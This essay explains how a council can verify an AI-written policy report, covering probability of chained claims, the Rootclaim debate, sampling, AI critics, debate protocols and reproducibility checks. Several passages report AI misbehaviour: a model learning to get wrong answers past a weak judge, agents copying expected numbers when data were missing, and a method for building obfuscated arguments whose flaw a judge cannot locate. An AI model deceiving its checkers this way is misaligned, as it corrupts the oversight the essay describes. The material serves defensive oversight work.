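Suppose the clerk has done all this and is now 98% sure of each remaining claim. If the verdict needs 20 such claims and they are independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the others, the probability that all of them hold is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

So there is a one-in-three chance that at least one of the 20 claims is false. With 35 claims, the chance that all are true drops below half. To be 95% sure that all 20 are true, the clerk would have to be about 99.7% sure of each.

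Claims in a real report are rarely independent. If all 20 depend on the same traffic database, they tend to be right or wrong together, and the probability that all hold could be as high as 98%. At worst, if no two are ever false at once, the probability is 60%. The result for independent claims falls between these limits.

The 67% is the probability that the whole argument is sound, not that its conclusion is true. A road charge could be worthwhile even if the AI's case for it contains an error. If a second, independent argument for the same conclusion also had a 67% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one of the two was sound would be about 89%.

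Multiplying probabilities can also make a claim look less likely than it is. Someone who is 90% sure of a claim might split it into five parts, feel 90% sure of each and multiply to get 59%, even though splitting the claim did not make it less likely. The mistake is to treat the parts as independent. Each probability after the first should be the chance that the part is true given that all the earlier parts are true. If the parts tend to be true together, these later probabilities will be well above 90%.

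### The Rootclaim debate

In a public debate on the origin of COVID-19, people carefully split the question into pieces and put numbers on them. *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes the debate in detail. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, had founded Rootclaim, a project that breaks disputed questions into separate pieces of evidence. For each piece, an analyst estimates how many times more likely it would be under one hypothesis than the other, and multiplies the odds by that ratio.

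Rootclaim had concluded that the virus probably leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer who had studied the question on his own, accepted and argued that the virus had passed naturally from animals to people. The two sides agreed on two judges: Will van Treuren, who had a background in microbiology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the genetics of the virus and how to combine the evidence.

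The lab leak debate worked well as a test of individual facts. Wilf's side pointed to 92 possible cases from before the first known ones at Wuhan's Huanan market, and Miller replied that World Health Organization investigators had examined and rejected them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* (2024), the investigators had picked the 92 from 76,253 hospital records and rejected all of them on clinical review. They also warned that they could not exclude earlier spread. The sub-claim can therefore be labeled fairly clearly: the 92 cases are not evidence of an earlier outbreak, but their rejection does not prove there was none.

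Both judges decided in favor of a natural origin. The debaters, the judges and two people who had followed the debate weighed the evidence and gave odds, which Alexander collected.

| Person | Role | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Miller | Argued for natural origin | About 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for natural origin |
| Eric Stansifer | Judge | About 1,300 to 1 for natural origin |
| Will van Treuren | Judge | About 285 to 1 for natural origin |
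| Daniel Filan | Viewer | About 25 to 1 for natural origin |
| Scott Alexander | Viewer | About 17 to 1 for natural origin |
| Saar Wilf | Argued for a laboratory leak | About 530 to 1 for a leak |

The estimates span 23 orders of magnitude. Miller's figure deserves little weight, since Alexander later explained that Miller was mocking the odds of 700 million to one that Wilf had mentioned during the debate. Without it, the highest and lowest estimates still differ by a factor of nearly 700,000.

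Both sides accepted that the first officially confirmed cases were at the Huanan market, but they disagreed about how strongly this favoured a natural origin. Miller reasoned that about one in 10,000 residents of Wuhan worked there, so a leak that could have surfaced anywhere in the city had about a one-in-10,000 chance of surfacing there. Wilf objected that a busy market is a likely place for any outbreak to become visible. He also thought that a natural outbreak had only a small chance of starting at a market. In Alexander's table, the market cases favour natural origin by a factor of 2 for Wilf and 2,000 for Stansifer, which accounts for about half of the gap between their final odds, counted in orders of magnitude.

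Wilf also objected more generally to extreme numbers. A DNA match that would occur by chance once in a billion cases does not make a suspect's guilt a billion times likelier, because a laboratory mix-up is far more probable than that. Rootclaim had made its own ratios less extreme to allow for such errors. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) argued that the judges then took something like an average of his moderate numbers and Miller's extreme ones, which favoured Miller.

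The principle is sound, but it probably does not explain the verdict, because both judges treated their calculations as secondary. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words of reasoning before giving any numbers, and doubted that the calculation was appropriate. Van Treuren thought that such methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because the intuitive judgements are hidden in the choice of evidence and numbers.

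Miller's calculation also shows how multiplying probabilities can go wrong. Miller treated two odd features of the virus's genome as separate coincidences, with chances of 1 in 10 and 1 in 20 if scientists had designed the virus. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200, but that is right only if a scientist who made one odd choice was no more likely to make the other. Miller's list had about twenty such stages.

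Splitting the argument produced some agreement. All four people without a stake in the bet took the same side, and Alexander had started at about 50–50. But they had all followed the same debate, and even Wilf conceded that Miller knew far more about the subject, so part of their agreement may reflect Miller's skill. They agreed much less on the strength of the evidence, with odds that differed by a factor of 77. On a closer question, that difference would be enough to turn odds of 8 to 1 in favour into more than 9 to 1 against.

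A later analysis split the evidence into fewer pieces but did not settle where covid came from. In 2025 the economist Andrew Levin used four ratios, 2.3, 20, 27 and 12, which multiply to about 14,900 to 1 in favor of a laboratory leak. In *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis of the origins of covid?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), who had not studied the biology, declined to say whether the result was right. He thought such calculations are hard mainly because analysts have to choose what counts as data, and because "laboratory leak" covers many scenarios, each of which would produce different evidence.

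Astral Codex Ten suggests that Rootclaim could test its method by training five people in it, having them analyse the same question independently, and seeing whether their numbers match. A council can do this on a small scale by asking two analysts to weigh the same labelled sub-claims separately. If they accept the same facts but reach very different odds, they need to find the inference on which they disagree and argue about that, because checking more citations won't resolve the disagreement.

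## Choosing which claims to check

Suppose the clerk needs half an hour to check one statement properly. Checking all 400 in the road-charge report would take 200 hours, or five working weeks, but the council votes next month. The clerk can therefore check only some of them, and can pick those either at random or by where an error seems likely or would matter most.

### What a random sample can establish

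If the clerk draws 59 statements at random and all of them are correct, the council can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the report's statements are wrong. This is the same calculation as in the election audit, where 0.95⁵⁹ came to just under 5%.

As a rule of thumb, if n checked statements are all correct, the error rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 checks. A report of only 400 statements needs fewer, because the clerk never draws the same statement twice. For that report, 55 checks are enough for the 5% limit and 211 for the 1% limit.

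With an error rate below 5%, as many as 19 of the 400 statements could still be false. If exactly one is false and it is a decisive claim, a sample of 59 has a 59/400, or about 15%, chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the clerk would have to check 380.

| False statements among the 400 | Chance that a sample of 59 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 8 | 72% |
| 20 | 96% |

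If the report contained eight false statements, as expected at 98% accuracy, the clerk would probably find at least one. That would be a good reason to distrust it, but the clerk would still have only a 15% chance of finding the false statement that matters.

Sampling works much better when a conclusion would still hold despite a few errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two-thirds of them do. The claim is false only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If that many were, the chance that 11 randomly chosen favourable studies were all sound would be at most 0.75¹¹, or about 4%, so 11 careful checks are enough however many studies there are.

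The case for the road charge is probably more fragile. If it depends on 20 claims that must all be true, the clerk should check all 20. The clerk can find them by supposing that a claim is false and working out whether the verdict would change, for example by halving the estimated response from drivers and recalculating the benefits. This takes some understanding of the argument, and the clerk may overlook a decisive claim, so it helps to have other ways of finding them.

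### Checking where the AI is unsure

One easy way to choose is to have an AI rate each claim repeatedly and check the claims on which its ratings are least consistent. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker and had it rate 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers as accurate or inaccurate. It rated each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common rating. The fact-checker was correct on 87.7% of all the sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or lower.

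Those 280 made up 15% of the sentences but about 47% of the fact-checker's mistakes. When Jain and colleagues replaced its ratings of those sentences with the majority view of human raters, accuracy on the whole set rose to 89.3%. They had picked the 62% threshold because it worked well on these sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

The other 53% of the mistakes were on sentences where the fact-checker gave the same wrong rating most of the time, so somebody else has to find those mistakes.

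### AI critics

A second AI can read the report and point out possible errors, as Christiano suggested for security flaws. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) described a way to test whether such critics help. Researchers plant a flaw in a real answer, show some people the original and others the flawed version, and compare how well people spot the flaw with and without the critic.

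Planted errors can also measure a critic on its own. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a critic from OpenAI's GPT-5 and planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The critic found 60% of them. They also ran it on published AI papers and checked the 316 mistakes it reported in 60 of those papers. They found that 263 (83%) were real. The critic was less good at telling which mistakes mattered. Human checkers considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes serious enough to affect a paper's results or mislead its readers, but the critic had marked only 62 of them as serious. A council that followed up only the objections marked as serious would have missed the other 24.

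A 60% chance of catching a decisive error would be a large improvement on 15%, but critics vary widely. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference papers and gave the papers to two open models. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the numbers and figures. In their ordinary reviews, neither model caught any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising. Both models are well behind today's best, so these rates are out of date, but better instructions may still help. The gain suggests asking a critic to verify specific things instead of asking for its opinion.

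A council can measure its own critic in the same way. If it plants 20 false statements in a copy of the road-charge report and the critic finds 12, the critic's true success rate is probably about 40% to 80%. Real errors may be harder to find, since people tend to plant obvious ones, as Leike acknowledged.

The critic may not need to be as capable as the AI it criticises. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model several years old, answered only 15.7% of a set of questions correctly, but a much stronger model agreed with 95.3% of its critiques of answers. The paper relied on that stronger model, not on people, to decide what was right.

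Adding more critics has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the errors of AI judges built from the same model had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 in one model family and 0.94 to 0.97 in another. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, n judges with correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so ten judges with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.4. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent.

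### Debate

A critic's objection may be wrong, and the clerk may be unable to tell. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes a remedy in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than either of them. They narrow the dispute until it depends on a claim the judge can check.

Suppose one system defends the claim that road charges caused the 15% fall in traffic. Its opponent objects that the estimate depends on one large city, which opened a tram line in the same year. The defender concedes the dependence on that city but says the line opened a year later. The clerk can now settle the dispute by looking up a date, without understanding the regression. If every round halves the part of the argument in dispute, nine rounds are enough to get from 400 statements to one.

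In theory, with perfect play on both sides, this lets a judge who can only do quick checks decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the only experiment in the 2018 paper used simple images. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest side needs only a manageable number of steps. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which brings back much of the work that debate was meant to save.

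Debaters may also learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers accepted and its accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. But in early runs the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long criticisms. The researchers had to impose limits of up to 150 words, which may have cut off some useful explanations.

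### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate works only if the honest side can say where the error is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which the honest side could not find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

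Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can choose a number X and split the claim into two parts, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these must be false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one is false, for one X after another, could use the answers to find the factors. So the honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct proof.

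Ordinary arguments can have this structure too, and Barnes and Christiano describe how to build such arguments. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong, then treats it as established in the rest of the argument. After several such steps, the debater is probably relying on some false claims, but neither side knows which.

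A critic of the road-charge report could be in the same position. It might know from many other cities that a 15% fall is implausible here without knowing which of the 400 statements is wrong. The clerk would again have to search at random. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a large argument deserves trust only if random checking would expose its flaws, either because the argument is small enough to search or because it is robust enough to survive a few errors. They believed that many important decisions lack such an argument.

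### Replacing accusations with probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes the need to locate the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into parts. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part whose probability it considers too high or too low and splits that part, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left. The prover's first reward is for agreeing with the estimator about the answer. After that, it can gain only by correctly predicting whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low.

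Suppose the prover splits a false claim into five parts, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can estimate that exactly one part is false and that each part is equally likely to be false. The whole claim is then certainly false, and each part has an 80% chance of being true. If the prover picks a part at random and bets that 80% is too low, it gains 20 points four times out of five and loses 80 points the fifth time. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

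An honest prover is sure to have the advantage only if it knows the answers to the parts into which it splits its claim and the split is stable. A split is stable if, when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, for some small number ρ. In the drug example, ρ is 4. For a conclusion that needs 20 claims to be true together, ρ is 20, because a 1% risk in each can add up to a 20% risk for the whole. The number of debates needed for training grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds, so with three rounds the 20-claim conclusion needs about 125 times as many debates as the drug example.

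If no stable split exists, the estimator can still defeat false arguments, but true ones may lose too. This is safer than letting false arguments win, but it means the protocol cannot confirm fragile arguments like the one for the road charge. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, not for each debate, so a council could not settle the matter with a single debate. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of parts in a split. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, which had defined stability incorrectly.

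A council should ask for a sturdier argument, one that supports the forecast with several independent kinds of evidence. The clerk can test such an argument by checking a sample of its claims.

### How well people judge with AI help

The theory assumes that people judge the last step correctly. Two recent experiments compared debate to a single AI adviser that argued for one answer and took questions. The researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer about half the time.

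*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19, judged factual claims about the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows how often people were right before and after the AI's help.

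| Experiment | Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate, 448 sessions | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser, 448 sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, about 90 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser, about 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, a judge who had started with the right answer faced an adviser arguing for the wrong one. Only 49% of these judges still had the right answer at the end, and only 40% of those with mainstream views did. Advisers arguing for the right answer corrected 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, so people were willing to change their minds but had trouble telling good advice from bad.

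The second experiment is weaker evidence for debate than its headline result suggests. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, which left more room for improvement. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could easily be chance with so few people. (The group sizes in the table are inferred from the published percentages.) The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

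Carro and colleagues found that combining judgements helped. Small groups that voted after a debate, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, were right 65.3% of the time. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Councillors who have watched a debate about a factual claim might therefore do better to write down their answers before they talk.

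Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Jain and colleagues tested other kinds of help on the 280 sentences for which their fact-checker had low confidence. People working alone were right 69.3% of the time. This rose to 73.3% when they saw the search results and quoted passages the AI had found, but not its conclusions. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict removed the benefit, because people then followed the AI when it was wrong. A one-round debate did not help either, perhaps because neither side had a chance to reply to the other. In a later round, when participants had more practice, even the quoted passages made no clear difference. Showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than they were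 alone.

A clerk should therefore get the sources and quotations first and the AI's opinion later, if at all. Even in the most favourable of these experiments, people were wrong at least about a quarter of the time. Debate is safer for finding the statement to look up than for deciding who is right.

### Dividing the clerk's time

Suppose the clerk has 50 hours, enough to check 100 claims. The clerk might check the 20 claims that look decisive, 21 that drew the critics' most serious objections, and a random sample of 59 from the remaining 359. If the report has one fatal error and it is not among the first 20 claims, a critic that catches 60% of errors and the random sample together have about a two-in-three chance of finding it, provided the clerk follows up the right objection.

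The draw should come after the AI has finalised the report and the critics have finished, so that the sample also tests the critics. If a sampled statement turns out to be false and the critics missed it, the council has less reason to assume that the 300 unchecked statements are sound just because no critic objected to them.

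## Rerunning the analysis from its data and code

The most important number in the road-charge report is the regression's estimate of how drivers respond to a charge. The AI calculated this number from data on 60 cities, so the clerk can't look it up in a source. But if the AI shares its data and code, someone else can run the code and see whether they get the same number. A mismatch could mean that the AI copied the result wrongly, ran a different analysis from the one it described, or wrote down a plausible number without running anything.

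### What a rerun can and cannot show

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) describes a project led by the Institute for Replication, which organises researchers to recheck published studies. In the paper, a claim is reproducible if the original data and methods give the same result, robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data also give that result, and replicable if the result appears again in new data.

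A successful rerun of the road charge analysis shows that the estimate follows from the AI's data and code, but not that the traffic counts are accurate or that another sensible regression would give a similar answer. To replicate the finding, the council would need data from cities outside the original 60, or from later years.

Rerunning code that contains a mistake gives the same wrong answer every time, so someone has to read the code as well as run it. *REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a published study whose code gave people recorded as "white" and people recorded as "other" the same value for race. The main findings changed significantly once the checkers corrected this. Such mistakes are common even in good journals. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, an earlier version of the Institute's study, reports coding errors in about 25% of the papers, not counting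 minor problems such as missing software.

### What the AI must hand over

A reproducibility package is the set of files that lets an outsider repeat an analysis. The council should ask for:

- the raw data as each city published them, or instructions for getting access;
- all the code, including the part that cleans the data, with the order in which to run it;
- the exact versions of the software;
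- the random seeds;
- a log of every run.

In the Institute's project, nearly every paper came with cleaned data, but only about 30% also supplied the raw data and the cleaning code. If the AI dropped four awkward cities while cleaning its data, rerunning the analysis from the cleaned data would reproduce the result exactly without revealing the omission.

Software versions matter because a newer version of a statistics program may handle the same command differently or fail to run it. Seeds, the starting points for generating random numbers, matter because some statistical methods use random numbers and give the same output only from the same seed. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, ran one published analysis three times and got 0.43, 0.40 and 0.41 for the same coefficient.

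The log should include the runs that the AI left out of its report, since these may show that it tried many regressions and kept the most convenient one. The system that runs the AI should record the log automatically, because a log that the AI writes afterwards is only another claim by the AI.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, argues that a complete package settles more in machine learning than in social science. An outsider with the seed, the data and the record of runs can reproduce a claimed machine-learning score exactly. A social-science result is an estimate about people, so someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether the calculation answers the question.

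### How a checker uses the package

The council would probably hire a statistician for this. A rerun will not reveal invented data, so the statistician could first download the traffic counts for a few cities from the cities' own websites and compare them with the counts in the package. The statistician would then delete every saved result, so that the code cannot copy them, and run the whole package on a clean computer.

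The statistician then compares each number with the one in the report. It helps to decide beforehand how close the two must be. A large study of reproducibility, described below, counted a result as approximately reproduced if it came within 15% of the original. For a reported 15% fall in traffic, that would allow anything from about 12.8% to 17.3%, and the charge could be worthwhile at one end of that range and wasteful at the other. With the same code, data, software and random seed, the council can usually expect a match to the last printed digit.

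Even if the number matches, the AI could have typed it into the code instead of computing it. The statistician can test for this by deleting several cities from the data and running the code again. If the estimate doesn't change at all, that is very suspicious.

Much of the work of rerunning an analysis is getting the code to run. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier, 2026) lists missing software packages, fragile file paths, conflicting versions and incomplete logic as frequent causes of failure. An AI that can write a regression can also test its data and code on a clean computer before delivering them, so the council has little reason to accept code that doesn't run.

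### How often human research passes

*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports on a random sample of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals. Data were available for only 24% of them. The project could test only 143 of the 600 papers, and of those, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% reproduced at least approximately.

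The results depended heavily on what materials the checkers had. The table uses figures from the accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones.

| What the checkers had | Papers (approx.) | At least approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 83 | 88% | 75% |
| The authors' data only | 22 | 73% | 43% |
| Only the sources the data came from | 40 | 38% | 11% |

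Careful researchers may be more willing to share their data and code, so sharing may not be what makes research reproducible. *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* (2026), a press release about the study, says that cause and effect still need investigation. But the table also reflects how much a checker has to guess. Without the code, a checker who gets a different number can't easily tell whether the authors made a mistake or described their method too vaguely.

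The Institute for Replication found a higher rate, 85%, in 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals. These journals require authors to share data and code, and the checkers fixed broken file paths and installed missing software before judging each article. The Institute calls its sample highly selective and says the rate may be an optimistic upper bound. Teams spent an average of 13 days on each article, including time spent trying other analyses. In those other analyses, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction.

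Testing a claim on new data is a harder test than rerunning the original analysis. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers on new data. They found a statistically significant result in the original pattern for 151 claims, or 55%. Thirteen definitions of success gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Some decline was to be expected, because they tested only positive findings, some of which would have been partly due to luck. The road-charge report's sources probably include many studies like these. Even if the AI exactly reproduces a published estimate and builds its forecast on it, the estimate may not hold in another city.

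### Handing the rerun to an AI agent

A council can't spend 13 days on every regression, so it will want to give the rerun to an AI agent, a system that can run programs and fix errors by itself. In an early test, Hu and colleagues asked agents to grade 112 social science papers from 1 (main findings irreproducible) to 4 (fully reproducible), using each paper and its package. The best existing agent chose the right grade 21.4% of the time, and an agent the researchers built for the task did so 36.6% of the time. Both did worse than giving every paper a 4, which would have been right 43% of the time.

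The Institute for Replication also compared people with AI directly. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of results, teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced 91%, and teams that let ChatGPT lead with minimal human guidance reproduced 37%. According to the January 2025 working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, human-only teams also found 0.7 more major errors per team than AI-assisted teams.

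The 37% figure is for chatbots from before 2025. Alizadeh and colleagues tested two newer, purpose-built coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex. Both models were recent when the study came out in 2026, but newer ones have since replaced them. The researchers took packages from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, removed titles, authors and saved results, and blocked web searches. They then gave the agents 221 tasks, such as reporting a particular coefficient to three decimal places.

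| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks on which the agent could not get a result | 0% | 17.8% |

Codex struggled mostly with setup work, such as installing missing software and correcting file paths written for another computer, even though the researchers had given it extra instructions for such problems. Without those instructions, it solved only 47.2% of the tasks. Claude Code managed without the extra instructions.

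The choice of tasks helped raise these rates. Apart from ten tasks that were impossible because data were missing, Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that had matched the published ones exactly in three manual runs. A council's package may not reproduce so reliably. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents more widely, on 93 tasks from 12 research areas that required them to turn published claims into working analyses and evidence. The best agent earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks, and the agents were weakest at validating their own results.

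A rerun that matches the report's estimate is stronger evidence than one that doesn't. If an agent that has never seen the estimate runs the code and gets the same number to three decimal places, coincidence is very unlikely. If it gets a different number, the agent may be at fault. An agent with 93.4% accuracy per number would fail to reproduce at least one of ten correct results about half the time, assuming its errors are independent. The statistician should therefore investigate a mismatch before accusing anyone.

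### Keeping the answer out of sight

The argument from coincidence fails if the agent can look up the answer. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their test with the original paper added to each package. Accuracy rose slightly, to 94.5% for Claude Code and 65.4% for Codex. But on the ten impossible tasks, the agents often copied the expected number from the paper instead of giving the correct answer, "No Data".

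In another version, the agents had the paper and instructions to explore other defensible approaches and choose the results closest to the published ones. Each agent tried the ten tasks three times, so the percentages correspond to these counts:

| What the agent received | Claude Code: impossible tasks recognised | Codex: impossible tasks recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Package only | 30 of 30 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
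| Package and paper | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 27 of 30 (90.0%) |
| Package, paper and instructions to match it | 21 of 30 (70.0%) | 18 of 30 (60.0%) |

Alizadeh and colleagues present the last row as evidence that leading instructions corrupt the check. That seems right for Codex. But Claude Code had already done about as badly with the paper alone, so its poor result probably came from seeing the answer. Ten tasks are too few to say much about the size of either effect.

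Results on 28 social science papers from an older benchmark support the same conclusion. Both agents scored 100% when they could see titles and authors. Without this information, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%.

The council should give the agent the package and a list of blank results to fill in, keep the road-charge report away from it, and have someone else compare its results with the report. It should ask the agent to report what the code produces, even if that is nothing, and not to confirm the 15%. Another sensible check is to give the agent a package with a missing file, without warning it, and see whether it reports the problem.

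### Rebuilding the analysis from its description

A rerun repeats any mistake in the code. A checker can avoid this by writing new code from the report's description of its method and running it on the same data.

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested whether agents can reproduce a paper's results from its methods and data. They used 48 papers that the Institute for Replication had found fully reproducible. One AI extracted each paper's methods without the results. An agent then received that description, the data and empty tables, and wrote its own code to fill in the tables. The researchers hid the results because, in early trials, agents that could see them often copied them.

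For the three best agents, 85% to 91% of coefficients had the same sign (positive or negative) as the original. Guessing "positive" every time would have matched 68% of the signs. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in an open-source framework called OpenCode, produced over 80% of its coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of the original, about the margin that statisticians usually allow for chance. These figures leave out coefficients that the agents failed to produce.

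An AI traced the discrepancies and most often attributed them to papers that did not describe their methods fully. For example, one paper did not say how its data recorded political parties, and an agent assumed that code 100 meant Democrats when the right code was 200. People who checked a sample of the AI's diagnoses confirmed only 33 of 49, so the ranking of causes is tentative.

The rebuilt numbers also varied from run to run. When Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times each on 20 papers, the results differed by more than 1.96 standard errors in 25% to 32% of the comparisons between runs. A single rebuild that doesn't match the road-charge report therefore proves little. If five rebuilds all show a much smaller fall in traffic, either the description is missing something important or the code doesn't do what the AI says it does.

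Agents are less useful for replication, because someone has to find new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) used 39 claims that human teams had already tested on new data, of which 20 had held up and 19 had not. When given the new data, an agent running GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the humans on 76.9% of the claims. When it had to search the web for data, it found everything the human team had used in only three of 19 cases. GPT-5 is an old model by now, but even a better search would fail if the right data doesn't exist.

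### When the data are confidential

Suppose the AI also used the phone-location records of 50,000 residents to estimate who would pay the charge. The council can't publish the records, because a phone's location each night usually identifies its owner even without a name. It can let a trusted third party rerun the analysis instead.

The Harvard Six Cities study is a well-known precedent. In 1993 it linked fine particles in the air to higher death rates among about 8,000 American adults. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality and declined to release the records. They later gave access to a team chosen by the Health Effects Institute, which receives money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry. The team audited the data, closely reproduced the main results and tried many other analyses. Its 2000 report largely upheld the study but found that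 the link was stronger among people with less education. In France, the certification agency cascad offers a more routine check, in which a reviewer reruns a study's code inside a secure data centre and certifies whether the results match.

Such checks can take a lot of time. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* describes an exercise in which five teams spent several hundred hours in total reproducing results from clinical trials, although its authors expect experienced teams to be faster.

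When the data are public, anyone who suspects a mistake can look for it, including people the council would never have thought to ask. With a third party, everyone else has to trust one checker's competence and honesty. The council can reduce this problem by publishing all the code with invented records in the same format, so that outsiders can at least run the code and look for errors. It can also let supporters and opponents of the charge choose the checker together. The Health Effects Institute's report was credible partly because its two funders had opposing interests.

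### The American dispute over open data

Whether regulators may rely on data that the public cannot see has become a political fight in the United States. In 2018 the EPA proposed requiring that the data behind its most important studies of pollution and health be public. The final rule, issued in January 2021, was milder and required the agency to give greater consideration to studies whose data were available for independent validation.

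Supporters argued that rules based on these studies cost companies and consumers a lot of money, and that the people who pay should be able to test the evidence. They held that trusting the researchers is not enough when an agency uses a study to impose legal duties. The low rates of data sharing that Miske and colleagues found, and the errors that checkers find when they do get access, make this argument more convincing.

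Opponents replied that the rule would push aside sound research for a reason unrelated to its quality. Health researchers often can't legally release medical records, and the data from older studies may no longer exist. Many opponents saw the Six Cities study as the real target, although independent researchers had already reanalysed it. They also pointed out that the rule would mainly affect evidence that pollution causes harm, so it would tend to weaken regulation even though it sounded neutral.

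The rule lasted less than a month. A federal court in Montana held that the EPA had wrongly treated it as procedural so it could take effect immediately. The court then struck down the rule at the new administration's request, without deciding whether the policy was good.

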